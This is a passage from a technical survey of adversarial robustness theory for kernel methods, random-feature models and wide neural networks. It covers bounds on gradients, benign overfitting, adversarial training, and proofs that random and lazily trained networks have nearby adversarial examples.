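The universal law does not constrain infinitely wide networks, because p is infinite. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, obtained bounds that still apply to these networks by considering only functions that kernel training can produce.

The linear case shows where these bounds come from. Suppose there are n training inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, with random labels of ±1. The shortest weight vector that fits them is w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which has length √n. With 100 examples, the slope is 10 and every training input is 0.1 from the decision boundary. This steepness comes from the noise, because if the labels had followed a linear rule w₀·x, the shortest fit would be a projection of w₀ and so no longer than w₀.

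Many kernels behave almost linearly on random high-dimensional data. On the unit sphere, the Gaussian kernel depends only on the inner product t = x·z, so write it as g(t). Random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so t is close to 0 and g(t) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)t. If n is much smaller than d and the random labels are balanced, the slope of the exact fit is then about

√n · g′(0) / (1 − g(0)).

For 100 examples, this is 8.8 at σ = 2, 5.8 at σ = 1 and 0.75 at σ = 0.5.

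Dohmatob measured non-robustness by the square root of the Dirichlet energy, using only the part of the gradient that runs along the sphere. A model "memorises" the data if its training error is at most half the lowest possible test error. For such models, the bounds are as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

| Model | Growth of the problem | Typical gradient is at least of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
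| Infinitely wide network, random features or NTK | d larger than n | √n |
| Random features with k neurons | k in proportion to d | √n |
| NTK with k neurons | k in proportion to d, and at most of order n | √(n/k) |

More generally, the bound is proportional to how far the training error falls below the lowest possible test error, so a model that fits only part of the noise has a smaller bound. Dohmatob also proved that the √n rate is exact for random features with ReLU activations, because the smallest-norm fit attains it.

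The results require label noise. Dohmatob states them for isotropic log-concave inputs, meaning that the inputs vary equally in every direction and the logarithm of their density is a concave function, as for a normal distribution. The theorems, however, use inputs distributed uniformly over the unit sphere. The infinite-width bound also holds for other kernels g(x·z) where g is smooth near 0 and g′(0) is not zero, including the Gaussian kernel.

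For the NTK with k neurons, p = kd, so √(n/k) equals the universal law's √(nd/p). Dohmatob's bound is stronger in one respect, because it applies to the typical gradient over the data rather than the maximum gradient, which a single narrow spike could make large.

A steep slope still does not determine the distance to the boundary. In the Gaussian example, shortening the length scale from 2 to 0.5 cuts the slope by a factor of 12, but it cuts the score at a new input by about the same factor. A new input is typically only about 1/√d = 0.036 from the boundary at all three length scales. (The labels in this example are pure noise, so there is no correct prediction to protect.)

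### Peaks in the gradient

Dohmatob also found in experiments that the gradient rises and falls as the number of examples n grows. For an NTK model with d = 50 and k = 40, trained on a linear rule plus noise, the gradient peaked sharply near n = kd = 2,000 for every activation function tested. With tanh and erf activations, it also peaked at n = k. For random-feature models, it peaked at n = d, and with tanh and erf also at n = k. The test error peaked in the same places. Dohmatob calls this "multiple descent" because the curves fall again after each peak.

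The peaks probably occur because the kernel matrix is nearly singular. When the number of examples is close to the number of independent directions that the features provide, an exact fit exists but needs very large weights. Dohmatob proved that the peak at n = k occurs for random features without a ridge penalty, but had no proof for the other peaks. More label noise made the peaks higher, and a ridge penalty removed them.

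### Activation functions and the linear part of the kernel

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, examined whether having enough parameters guarantees robustness. They defined the sensitivity at a test input z as ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖, which is approximately the change in the score per unit of relative perturbation. They counted a model as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows. Both models they studied fit the training labels exactly.

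For random features, they proved that the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples, however many neurons are added. The value of n^(1/6) is only about 3 for a thousand examples and 10 for a million. The result requires many more neurons than examples or input dimensions, far fewer examples than d^(3/2), where d is the input dimension, and a smooth activation function whose average slope is not zero, such as tanh.

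For the NTK of a two-layer network with an even activation function, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the universal law, so the model becomes robust once it has about as many parameters as the law requires. But the bound requires n to be at most of order k, and k at most of order d, so it covers only training sets with no more examples than input dimensions, up to a constant factor.

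The two results differ because of how the score at z changes as z moves. That change depends on the weights, which come from the inverse of the kernel matrix, and on how the similarity between z and each training input changes. Bombari and colleagues collect these changes in similarity in an "interaction matrix". For random features, the interaction matrix and the kernel matrix both grow in proportion to the number of neurons k, so k cancels. Adding neurons therefore eventually stops reducing the sensitivity, which levels off at a value set by the limiting kernel.

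The size of the interaction matrix depends on the square of the activation's average slope, which equals g′(0) for the limiting kernel. An even activation has an average slope of zero, so the kernel has no linear term and starts with a term in t². With n = 100 random examples and d = 784, the exact fit with the kernel t² has a slope of about 2√(n/d) = 0.7 at a new input, compared with 10 for a linear kernel.

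The contrast is therefore mostly between activation functions, and doesn't show that the NTK is more robust than random features in general. In experiments with random features, as the number of neurons grew, the sensitivity levelled off for tanh but kept falling for x². The NTK behaved the same way, and with tanh it levelled off at about ten times the value for x². The difference also appeared on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

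An even activation also limits what the model can learn. Both models then give x and −x the same score, so neither can learn a linear rule such as w₀·x. For images with the average image subtracted, an image and something like its photographic negative get the same label. The NTK theorem bounds the sensitivity but does not say whether the model predicts well. (Adversarial training of random features is a separate problem, since these results concern ordinary training.)

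### The ridge penalty

In kernel ridge regression with penalty λ, a label component of size a along a kernel matrix eigenvector with eigenvalue μ adds μa²/(μ + λ)² to the squared RKHS norm of the fitted function. With a = 1 and no penalty, it adds 1,000 when μ = 0.001 and 0.1 when μ = 10. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.098 in both cases, but the model fits 99% of the component when μ = 10 and only 1% when μ = 0.001.

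The penalty helps only if the signal and the noise lie in different directions. When the training inputs are all perpendicular, every eigenvalue is the same, so the penalty shrinks every score by the same factor and no prediction changes. Dohmatob found something similar for random features on the sphere, where a fixed penalty leaves the typical gradient at order √n.

If the eigenvalues differ greatly, a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that such a model can be very easy to attack even when the true function is robust.

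An example illustrates their mechanism. Each input has one useful coordinate x₁ with variance 1, and 100,000 useless ones with variance 0.00001 each. The label is x₁ plus noise of variance 0.1, and there are 1,000 training examples. The useless part of each input has a length of about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to those of the other inputs. The smallest-norm fit can therefore use the useless coordinates to fit each example's noise, with little effect on its predictions for the others.

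At a new input, the absorbed noise adds only about 1,000 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.001 to the squared error. But the weight vector has length √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, so an attacker who moves the input along it can change the prediction by 1 with a perturbation of length 0.1. The same perturbation would change the true function by at most 0.1. The table shows, to a good approximation, the effect of a ridge penalty. Its last column treats the sign of the prediction as a class label.

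| λ | Squared error against the true function | Change from an l2 attack of 0.1 | Distance to the boundary if the true score is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0011 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 99 | 0.0083 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Here a moderate penalty improves both accuracy and robustness. Hao and Zhang prove that this is not always possible. In their first theorem, the ordinary error of the smallest-norm fit goes to zero as n grows, while its error under attack goes to infinity for any fixed l2 budget. The result requires the noise variance to be much larger than T/n, where T is the total variance of the weak directions (1 in the example). Without noise, the fit is a projection of the true weight vector and stays robust.

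Another theorem covers every ridge penalty. It applies when the signal is also spread over many directions whose variances fall slowly, so that no penalty can suppress the noise without losing part of the signal. In that case, either the error under attack diverges or the ordinary error becomes arbitrarily many times larger than that of the unpenalised fit. Hao and Zhang describe the result as showing that the ordinary and adversarial errors cannot both be small, which is stronger than what the theorem proves. Since the unpenalised error goes to zero, a penalised model's ordinary error could also go to zero, only more slowly.

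The conditions are also far from practical. In one of their examples, the input dimension is e^(n^(3/4)) for n training points, which is about 10⁷⁷ when n is 1,000. They prove a similar result for gradient descent on the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network, where the input dimension must be much larger than n and the width much larger than the square of the input dimension.

Fitting noise does not always harm robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error, with and without attacks, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own results because the noise level in that setting is low.

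### Isotropic data, regression and images

Isotropic inputs are a poor model of images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and images of the same class resemble each other. Jacot and colleagues found that the leading eigenvalues on MNIST digits were far apart, whereas random points on a sphere give many similar ones. The ridge penalty can therefore shrink some directions much more than others on images, and has less scope to do so in Dohmatob's setting. Hao and Zhang's unequal variances are more realistic, though their useless coordinates are independent random numbers.

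The training sets are also too large for several of the theorems. MNIST has 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, but the infinite-width bounds hold only when there are more dimensions than examples. The random-feature result of Bombari and colleagues requires the number of examples to be well below d^(3/2), where d is the input dimension. For MNIST, d^(3/2) is about 22,000.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real data, but call the comparison highly speculative. They suggest replacing the number of pixels with an effective dimension d, which other researchers estimate at slightly more than 10 for MNIST. With d = 15, the bound of 2.2 falls to 0.3. Since MNIST's labels are not random, they also suggest counting as noise the few per cent of images that good models misclassify. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust MNIST network needs between 1 and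 10 million parameters. In the experiments they cite, adversarially trained networks became robust with between 0.2 and 3 million parameters.

Squared error is another source of mismatch. In the table above, raising λ from 9 to 99 makes the squared error about 40 times larger because the penalty shrinks the useful weight by 9%. The model still improves as a classifier, since shrinking a score does not change its sign. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness in regression may therefore disappear in classification. Peter describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that avoids this problem by directly bounding the distance to the decision boundary. If a classifier fits all n labels and comes from a finite class whose size has logarithm p ≥ n, the expected distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d).

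These results are consistent with the robustness that Yadav and colleagues measured on greyscale images. The most pessimistic theorems concern models that fit every label, but Yadav and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty of their support vector machines and ridge regression models for accuracy, so these models did not have to fit every label.

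## Whether more random features help or hurt robustness

The results of Dohmatob and of Bombari and colleagues concern random-feature models trained in the ordinary way, but adding features can have the opposite effect under adversarial training. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022; *Annals of Statistics*, 2024), Hassani and Javanmard calculated how well an adversarially trained random-feature model predicts under attack, and found that extra features often make its predictions worse. Yadav and colleagues later added features to models trained on images in the ordinary way, found that robustness mostly rose, and questioned whether the theory holds in practice.

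### The model

In the analysis, each input x has d independent standard normal coordinates. The label is y = β·x plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. The model is

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ ς(wⱼ·x), with ς(t) = max(t, 0) − 0.40.

The m directions wⱼ are random unit vectors that stay fixed, so training only chooses the weights θ. The constant 0.40 gives each feature an average of zero. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case squared error on n training examples under l2 perturbations of size up to ε, with no ridge penalty. Hassani and Javanmard let n, d and m grow together at fixed ratios, and a model is over-parameterised when m exceeds n. They chose random features because a linear model has d parameters, so changing its size means changing the data.

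### From a training problem to five numbers

The worst-case error at an input has no exact formula, but in the limit it becomes simple. Each feature is linear on either side of its kink at wⱼ·x = 0. A perturbation of fixed length can't line up with many random directions at once, so it pushes only a negligible share of the features across their kinks. The model is therefore almost linear within the budget, and

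largest |y − f(x + δ)| ≈ |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖.

The resulting loss looks like the one Ribeiro and colleagues derived for feature-space perturbations, with the gradient's length in place of the RKHS norm.

The gradient's length turns out to be nearly the same at almost every input. Call it G. Next, split each feature into t/2 and a nonlinear remainder. Summing the linear parts gives v·x, where v = ½ Σⱼ θⱼwⱼ. The remainders behave, for the purpose of computing errors, like independent random noise. (This step is called Gaussian equivalence.) With M² for the average squared error without an attack, the formulas simplify to approximately

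The average squared error under attack is M² + 1.6 ε M G + ε²G², where M² = τ² + ‖v − β‖² + 0.09‖θ‖² and G² = ‖v‖² + 0.25‖θ‖².

The remaining step is to find the θ that training selects, which depends on a large random matrix of features. Hassani and Javanmard use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which applies to problems that minimise over one vector and maximise over another, with a random matrix linking the two. The theorem replaces the matrix with two random vectors without changing the limiting answer. The new problem depends on the vectors being optimised mostly through their lengths, so it reduces to a min-max problem over five numbers that a computer solves quickly. The results of gradient descent on simulated data with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched the predictions.

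### Where the minimum lies

The curves show the squared error under attack as the number of features per training example, m/n, grows.

| Budget ε | Noise variance τ² | n/d | Shape of the curve | Lowest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 0 | 0.5 | 3 | peak at m = n, then falls | as m/n grows without limit |
| up to 0.5 | 0 | 3 | eventually rises | at a finite m/n above 1 |
| up to 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | eventually rises | at a finite m/n above 1 |
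| 1 or more | several values | 3 | rises to a peak beyond m = n, then falls | at m/n near 0 |
| 0.1 | one of several | 100 or 1,000 | rises over the whole plotted range | at the smallest m/n plotted |

At another noise level, with ε = 0.1, the lowest error came at m < n whenever n/d was 10 or more. A larger budget moved the peak to the right.

For budgets of 1 or more, the trained model did worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1 + τ². Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, but the budget largely explains it. Moving the input by 1 along β changes the correct answer by 1, which is as much as the noiseless label typically varies. Without noise, the true function β·x has an error of 1 at a budget of 1, the same as always predicting zero, and the best linear function only reduces this to 0.90. With τ² = 0.5, the best linear function has an error of 1.499, barely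 below the 1.5 from always predicting zero, and fitting a finite sample adds error. Researchers who attack image classifiers try to choose budgets that don't change the correct label, so the curves for small ε are more relevant.

### Why extra features hurt an adversarially trained model

The formulas above suggest a reason for the rise at small ε. With many more features than examples, the nonlinear remainders alone can match every training label, and they need only small weights to do it. If the typical label has size 1, this fit has

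G² ≈ 2.75 n/m.

At 100 features per example the slope is about 0.17, compared with 1 for the true function. Adversarial training penalises slope, so it favours the nearly flat fit. For normally distributed inputs, a function with a small average squared gradient is nearly constant, and this one predicts roughly zero at any new input. By this argument the error should approach 1 + τ² as m/n grows, for every fixed ε above zero. This agrees with the curves at small budgets, which rise, and with those at large budgets, which fall after their peak but stay above 1 + τ².

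Bubeck and Sellke's sum of bumps has the same defect, since it fits all the labels smoothly but is useless away from the training points. Ordinary least squares avoids this because it selects the smallest θ rather than the smallest slope. As m grows, the linear part and the remainders both need less weight, in the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't shift towards the remainders.

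Hassani and Javanmard point out that the universal law of robustness concerns models that fit their training data closely, and that a robust model may do better with a looser fit. Donhauser and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that avoiding an exact fit improves robust generalisation in linear models.

### Adding features on image data

Yadav and colleagues varied the number of random features from 10,000 to 60,000 on the ten-class versions of FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. They trained the output layer with squared error or cross-entropy, each with a ridge penalty, and repeated the runs with several random seeds.

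With Gaussian features, accuracy on both unchanged and attacked images rose with the number of features, for either loss and under both PGD and SPSA. With enough features, these models were in many cases more robust than the networks given standard training. On FashionMNIST at 8/255, a Gaussian model with 50,000 features had 42.9% robust accuracy, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and 50.7% for the Gaussian support vector machine.

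Part of the rise is probably due to the model getting closer to its kernel machine. Approximating a kernel's slopes takes many more random features than approximating its values. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 on 784 pixels, the typical error in a kernel value is about 1/√m, or 0.01 at 10,000 features. The typical error in its gradient is about √(d/m)/σ, which is 0.14 at 10,000 features and 0.06 at 60,000, while the kernel's steepest slope is 0.30. An attacker can exploit these gradient errors even when they barely affect accuracy on unchanged images.

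Laplacian features behaved differently. With squared error, accuracy on unchanged images rose with the number of features, but robust accuracy varied erratically and did not improve. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy rose under both attacks, but PGD greatly overestimated it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for two models with 50,000 features, both trained with cross-entropy. The datasets differ, so only the gap between the attacks is comparable.

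| Budget | Gaussian, FashionMNIST, PGD | SPSA | Laplacian, KMNIST, PGD | SPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1/255 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
| 4/255 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 85.8 | 56.3 |
| 8/255 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 55/255 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 59.4 | 8.0 |

The exact Laplacian kernel machine with logistic loss kept 85.1% accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at a perturbation size of 8/255, and 88.0% under SPSA. The 50,000-feature approximation was within 3 points of it on unchanged images but 58 points behind it under the same SPSA attack. Adding features doesn't remove the few very long directions that distort the model's gradient. The length of the longest of m Cauchy directions grows roughly in proportion to m, which cancels the division by m, so the error in the gradient never averages out. Yadav and colleagues leave open why the two losses behave differently,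 and they warn against taking the white-box figures for these models at face value. Their two-class comparisons of Laplacian features with neural networks used PGD, so the results probably overstate robustness too.

### Whether the experiment contradicts the theory

Yadav and colleagues write that their results cast doubt on the practical validity of the 2022 analysis, and suggest that its assumption of isotropic features makes it too pessimistic. That conclusion is stronger than their experiment allows, because the analysis covers training that minimises the worst-case loss, and none of their random-feature models were adversarially trained. Bombari and colleagues' theory is closer to ordinary training. In it, a random-feature model's sensitivity levels off as neurons are added, and the Gaussian results are compatible with that.

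The range of widths was also limited. These datasets have 60,000 training images each, so if the models trained on all of them, m/n ran only from 0.17 to 1 and no ten-class model was over-parameterised. The two-class FashionMNIST problems have 12,000 images each, so the two widths tested on them, 5,000 and 20,000 features, fall on either side of m = n. The limited range alone doesn't remove the disagreement. The images have 784 pixels, so n/d is about 77, and at comparable ratios the ε = 0.1 curves for adversarially trained models reach their lowest error below m = n.

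A rough calculation suggests that switching from regression to classification would not help much, even though the problem in the theory is that predictions shrink to zero and a classifier ignores the size of its score. As m/n grows, the useful part of the prediction shrinks like n/m, while the noise from the nonlinear remainders shrinks only like √(n/m), so the sign of the prediction also becomes less reliable.

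The suspicion about isotropic inputs is more promising. A function that is flat around every training point fails on random inputs because a new input is far from all the training points. Images of the same class resemble each other, so a function flat around one training image may still give the right answer for a similar test image.

### Structured data

Exact analyses of adversarial training have since moved beyond isotropic inputs, at least for simpler models. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs whose coordinates fall into blocks. Blocks can differ in variance, in relevance to the label, and in how far the attacker can move them. The errors with and without an attack follow from eight equations in eight unknowns. With one block and plentiful training data,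 every form of adversarial training they considered performs the same. With several blocks, defending some directions reduces accuracy while defending others doesn't. Isotropic data can't show this difference, which supports part of the objection by Yadav and colleagues.

*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) is an analysis of training by stochastic gradient descent on normally distributed inputs with general covariance. For adversarial least squares, the error evolves, up to constant factors, as in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that adapt during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, so an ordinarily trained linear model with a well-chosen ridge penalty can reach the same solution. In random-feature models the two kinds of training may differ more, because a ridge penalty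 limits the size of θ, while adversarial training limits the slope.

The models studied by Tanner and colleagues and by Sabelli have as many trained weights as input dimensions, so their results can't show how width affects robustness.

### An experiment that would decide it

One could train the same random-feature model ordinarily and adversarially on images, on Gaussian vectors with the images' covariance, and on isotropic Gaussian vectors. A linear rule would label the synthetic inputs. With 5,000 training examples, widths from 500 to 50,000 would cover ratios of features to examples (m/n) from 0.1 to 10 and stay within the sizes that Yadav and colleagues already ran. Ordinary training took about a second per model in their runs. The features should be ReLU or Gaussian, to avoid the gradient masking that occurs with the Laplacian kernel, and the ridge penalty should be zero in one set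 of runs and tuned in another.

If robust accuracy falls at large widths under adversarial training on all three kinds of input, the theory holds in practice and the 2026 ablation measured something else. If it falls only on the isotropic vectors, the theory fails on the other inputs because it assumes isotropy. If it falls on both synthetic sets but not on images, matching the covariance isn't enough, and the theory needs a better model of how images cluster.

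## Proofs that random and lazily trained wide networks can be attacked

If the output layer of a random-feature model is random too, the network has learned nothing, but the sign of its output still sorts inputs into two classes. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proved that nearly every input to such a network lies close to the boundary between the classes, and one group extended the proof to lazily trained networks. (An untrained network has no correct answers, so an attack on it counts as successful if it changes the sign of the output.)

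### The scaling argument

Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ς(wⱼ·x),

where each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, each weight vector wⱼ has independent normal entries of variance 1/d, and the input x has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain the vulnerability by comparing the size of the output with the size of its gradient.

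Each wⱼ·x is a standard normal variable t. The signs aⱼ are random, so the terms of the output largely cancel, and the output has mean zero and variance E[ς(t)²]. For ReLU, ς(t) = max(t, 0), the variance is 1/2, so the output has a typical size of 0.71. The input gradient is (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ς′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ. Each wⱼ has length about 1, so the same cancellation gives the gradient a squared length of about E[ς′(t)²], which is also 1/2 for ReLU.

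The gradient also barely changes over a short step. For a smooth activation, it changes by an amount of order 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithms. The slope of a ReLU changes only at zero, so the gradient changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image, a step of length 1 in a fixed direction switches about 0.6% of the units and changes the gradient by about 11% of its length.

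The network is therefore almost linear over such a step, and the distance to the boundary is about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is of order 1. The input has length √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so a perturbation of length 1 is about 1.8% of the input's length. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, this is a change of about 2.3/255 per pixel.

Random noise of length 1 would change the output by only about 0.013, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The input is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient, typically at an angle of about 89 degrees. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x exactly, so its output is small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming Goodfellow's explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

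### Shrinking layers, deeper networks and unlimited width

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first of these proofs for Euclidean distance. It covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Earlier work by Shamir and colleagues had shown that changing a few input coordinates can fool a ReLU network, but put no limit on the size of the changes. Daniely and Schacham illustrate the problem with a linear classifier whose weights are at most 1/√d and whose score is at least 1. Flipping the score's sign by altering one coordinate requires a change of at least √d, or 55 in the example above, although valid inputs run only from −1 to 1.

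Their proof allows the gradient to change direction. When layers get narrower with depth, any sufficiently large subset of a layer's units passes on enough of the signal to keep the gradient from becoming short anywhere near the input. Following the gradient for a distance of order √(ln d) therefore changes the output by more than its initial size, though the attacker may need many small steps to track the changes in direction.

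Daniely and Schacham's proof places no condition on the data. Other theorems had shown that if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, every classifier that splits them into sizeable classes has adversarial examples. Those theorems cannot explain failures on tasks that people solve robustly, whereas this proof applies even if a robust classifier exists.

Bubeck and colleagues then proved that one gradient step is enough, and that the hidden layer need not be narrower than the input. For ReLU, the width must be larger than about d(log d)² and much smaller than exp(d^0.24). They also ran the attack on random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it changed the sign for all 10,000 samples once d and m exceeded 50. That success rate overstates the result, because they allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. At d = 50, the largest step has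 length about 14, twice that of the input. A more informative result is that the smallest successful multiple stayed about the same as d and m grew.

For ReLU networks, an attacker can use the same direction for nearly all inputs, choosing only its sign for each one. Since ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the network contains the linear function ½v·x, where v = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ. A step along v changes the output by about 0.5 per unit of length, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the step must be about 1.4 times as long as along the gradient.

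*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step attack to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The perturbation is again of order 1/√d of the input's length, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The theorem shows how the perturbation scales but is of little use for networks of practical size, because its proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D the largest width and C a constant. With one hidden layer, D = 3,072 and C = 1, that is about 10²¹⁷ units.

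Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. By the kernel recursion for infinitely wide networks, the outputs of a random ReLU network without biases at two perpendicular inputs become more correlated as depth grows. The correlation is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two, 0.60 with three and more than 0.99 with a hundred. At any one input, however, the gradient of a random ReLU network is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the depth, so the linear estimate still puts the boundary about 1 away. In a very deep network, the gradient must therefore change before the attacker completes a step of that length.

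These proofs all failed for networks of exponential width, so they didn't cover the infinitely wide limit that matters for kernels. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed any continuous, non-constant activation whose slope is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The difficulty is that the attack direction depends on the same random weights as the network. They observed that it does so only through a few projections, so they could fix those projections, redraw the rest of the weights, and calculate the joint distribution of the output before and after the attack step. This requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not throughout a ball.

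Their limit also gives the chance of success for a step of given length. For ReLU, it equals the probability that a standard normal number is smaller in magnitude than the step length:

| Step length | Share of input length at d = 3,072 | Chance that the sign changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 38% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 68% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 95% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 99.7% |

With the even activation t², a step of length 1 succeeds about 75% of the time. Even activations can make a fitted NTK model robust, as Bombari and colleagues found, but they don't protect an untrained network.

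Input scale matters for some activations, such as Montanari and Wu's example ς(t) = max(t − 1, 0). If the input's norm is much smaller than √d, nearly every hidden unit stays off, and a small change to the input does nothing.

Daniely and Schacham had conjectured that convolutional networks are vulnerable too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) address this case.

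### A lower bound from the Gaussian process limit

The attack theorems give an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the distance is usually no smaller than this bound, up to logarithmic factors. They used the fact that an infinitely wide random network is a draw from a Gaussian process.

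Suppose the output at x has a standard deviation of at least C‖x‖, and the kernel's feature map has Lipschitz constant at most MC. Within a Euclidean ball of radius r, the largest change in the random function is of order r√d · MC, because the attacker can combine d independent directions. That change can match the initial output only when r reaches about ‖x‖/(M√d). De Palma and colleagues prove the result for l1 distance and convert it to the other norms. In each norm, the smallest successful perturbation is at least of order 1/√d times the input's length.

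For fully connected networks, M is 1. For convolutional networks, M² is the number of input pixels divided by the number of pixels left before the final flattening step. Reducing a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 therefore gives M = 4 and a guarantee a quarter as large as with M = 1.

The constants make the guarantee very loose. For d = 3,072, M = 1 and a 10% chance of failure, the guaranteed l2 distance is about 0.0008. The linear estimate puts 10% of inputs within 0.13 of the boundary, so the guaranteed distance is about 160 times smaller than the estimate.

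A second bound applies when the attacker chooses a direction without knowing the weights. With 90% probability, moving the input along that direction by up to 6.1% of its length, or 3.4 units at d = 3,072, does not change the output's sign. By comparison, a gradient step of length 3 changes the sign 99.7% of the time.

In experiments on random residual networks, the median attack distance grew like √d in the l1 norm, stayed constant in the l2 norm and shrank like 1/√d in the l∞ norm, as predicted. De Palma and colleagues then trained networks of the same architecture on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the distances for training and test images stayed close to those for random networks. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the distances by roughly a factor of three.

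The Gaussian process result applies to a random function drawn from the prior, before any training. It extends to Bayesian training if the true labels come from a random network of the same kind, because a draw from the posterior, averaged over the possible labels, has the same distribution as a draw from the prior. But the true labels then also change within the same short distance, so many of the perturbations that flip the classifier may also change the correct label. The result does not cover a Gaussian process classifier that uses the posterior mean, because averaging over draws removes much of their random variation.

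### The lazy-training theorem

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022; not the Wang of the 2021 thesis) proved that the attack also works on two-layer ReLU networks after lazy training. This matters because a proof about untrained networks might not apply to useful ones. The paper uses inputs of length 1 and weights of variance 1, so the initial output is still of order one, but the initial gradient has length about √(d/2), or 39 at d = 3,072. The relative size of the perturbation is unchanged.

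The theorem fixes an input x and a constant C₀. With high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length of order 1/√d changes the prediction at x for every network that satisfies two conditions:

- Training has moved each hidden unit's weight vector by at most C₀/√m and left the output weights aⱼ fixed.
- The width m is at least d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24).

With C₀ = 10 and m = 100,000, each weight vector can move at most 0.03, or 0.06% of its length at d = 3,072. But about half the units are active at any input, and by moving in a coordinated way they can change the output by up to C₀/2, which is enough to fit labels of ±1. Earlier theorems had guaranteed low test error for networks in this regime.

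The same movement can change the gradient by only about C₀/2. The gradient also changes because some units switch on or off at x when their weights move. At most about √m of the m units do so, and they change the gradient by an amount of order √d/m^(1/4), which is small at the required widths. The trained network therefore keeps a gradient of order √d, while its output stays of order one. It can classify well because the coordinated movement determines the sign of the output at ordinary inputs, but the random initial function is still much steeper than the function that training adds to it.

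The theorem covers every set of weights within the allowed distance, so it applies to any training algorithm that keeps the weights within that limit, including adversarial training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the error under attack is at least 90% for any data distribution on the unit sphere. An earlier convergence proof for adversarial training, by Gao and colleagues in 2019, assumed that a robust network exists near the starting point, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be wrong.

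With the unknown constants set to 1, no network width satisfies both conditions at ordinary input sizes. For d = 3,072, the width would have to be at least 230 million and at most about 960. The conditions first become compatible when d is about 3 million, the input size of a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel colour photograph, and the network would then need about 10¹⁵ hidden units.

Experiments show the predicted scaling at much smaller sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, on images shrunk to between 25 and 784 pixels, and stopped training if any weight vector moved farther than C₀/√m. All the networks had less than 1% test error. The gradient grew roughly like √d, and the smallest successful perturbation, relative to the image's length, shrank like 1/√d. With adversarial training, C₀ = 10 and 1,000 hidden units, robust accuracy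 fell sharply at a perturbation budget of about 5/√d. For full-size images that is 18% of the image's length, compared with 1.8% in the example above, because d is smaller and because of the factor of 5.

### Subtracting the initial function

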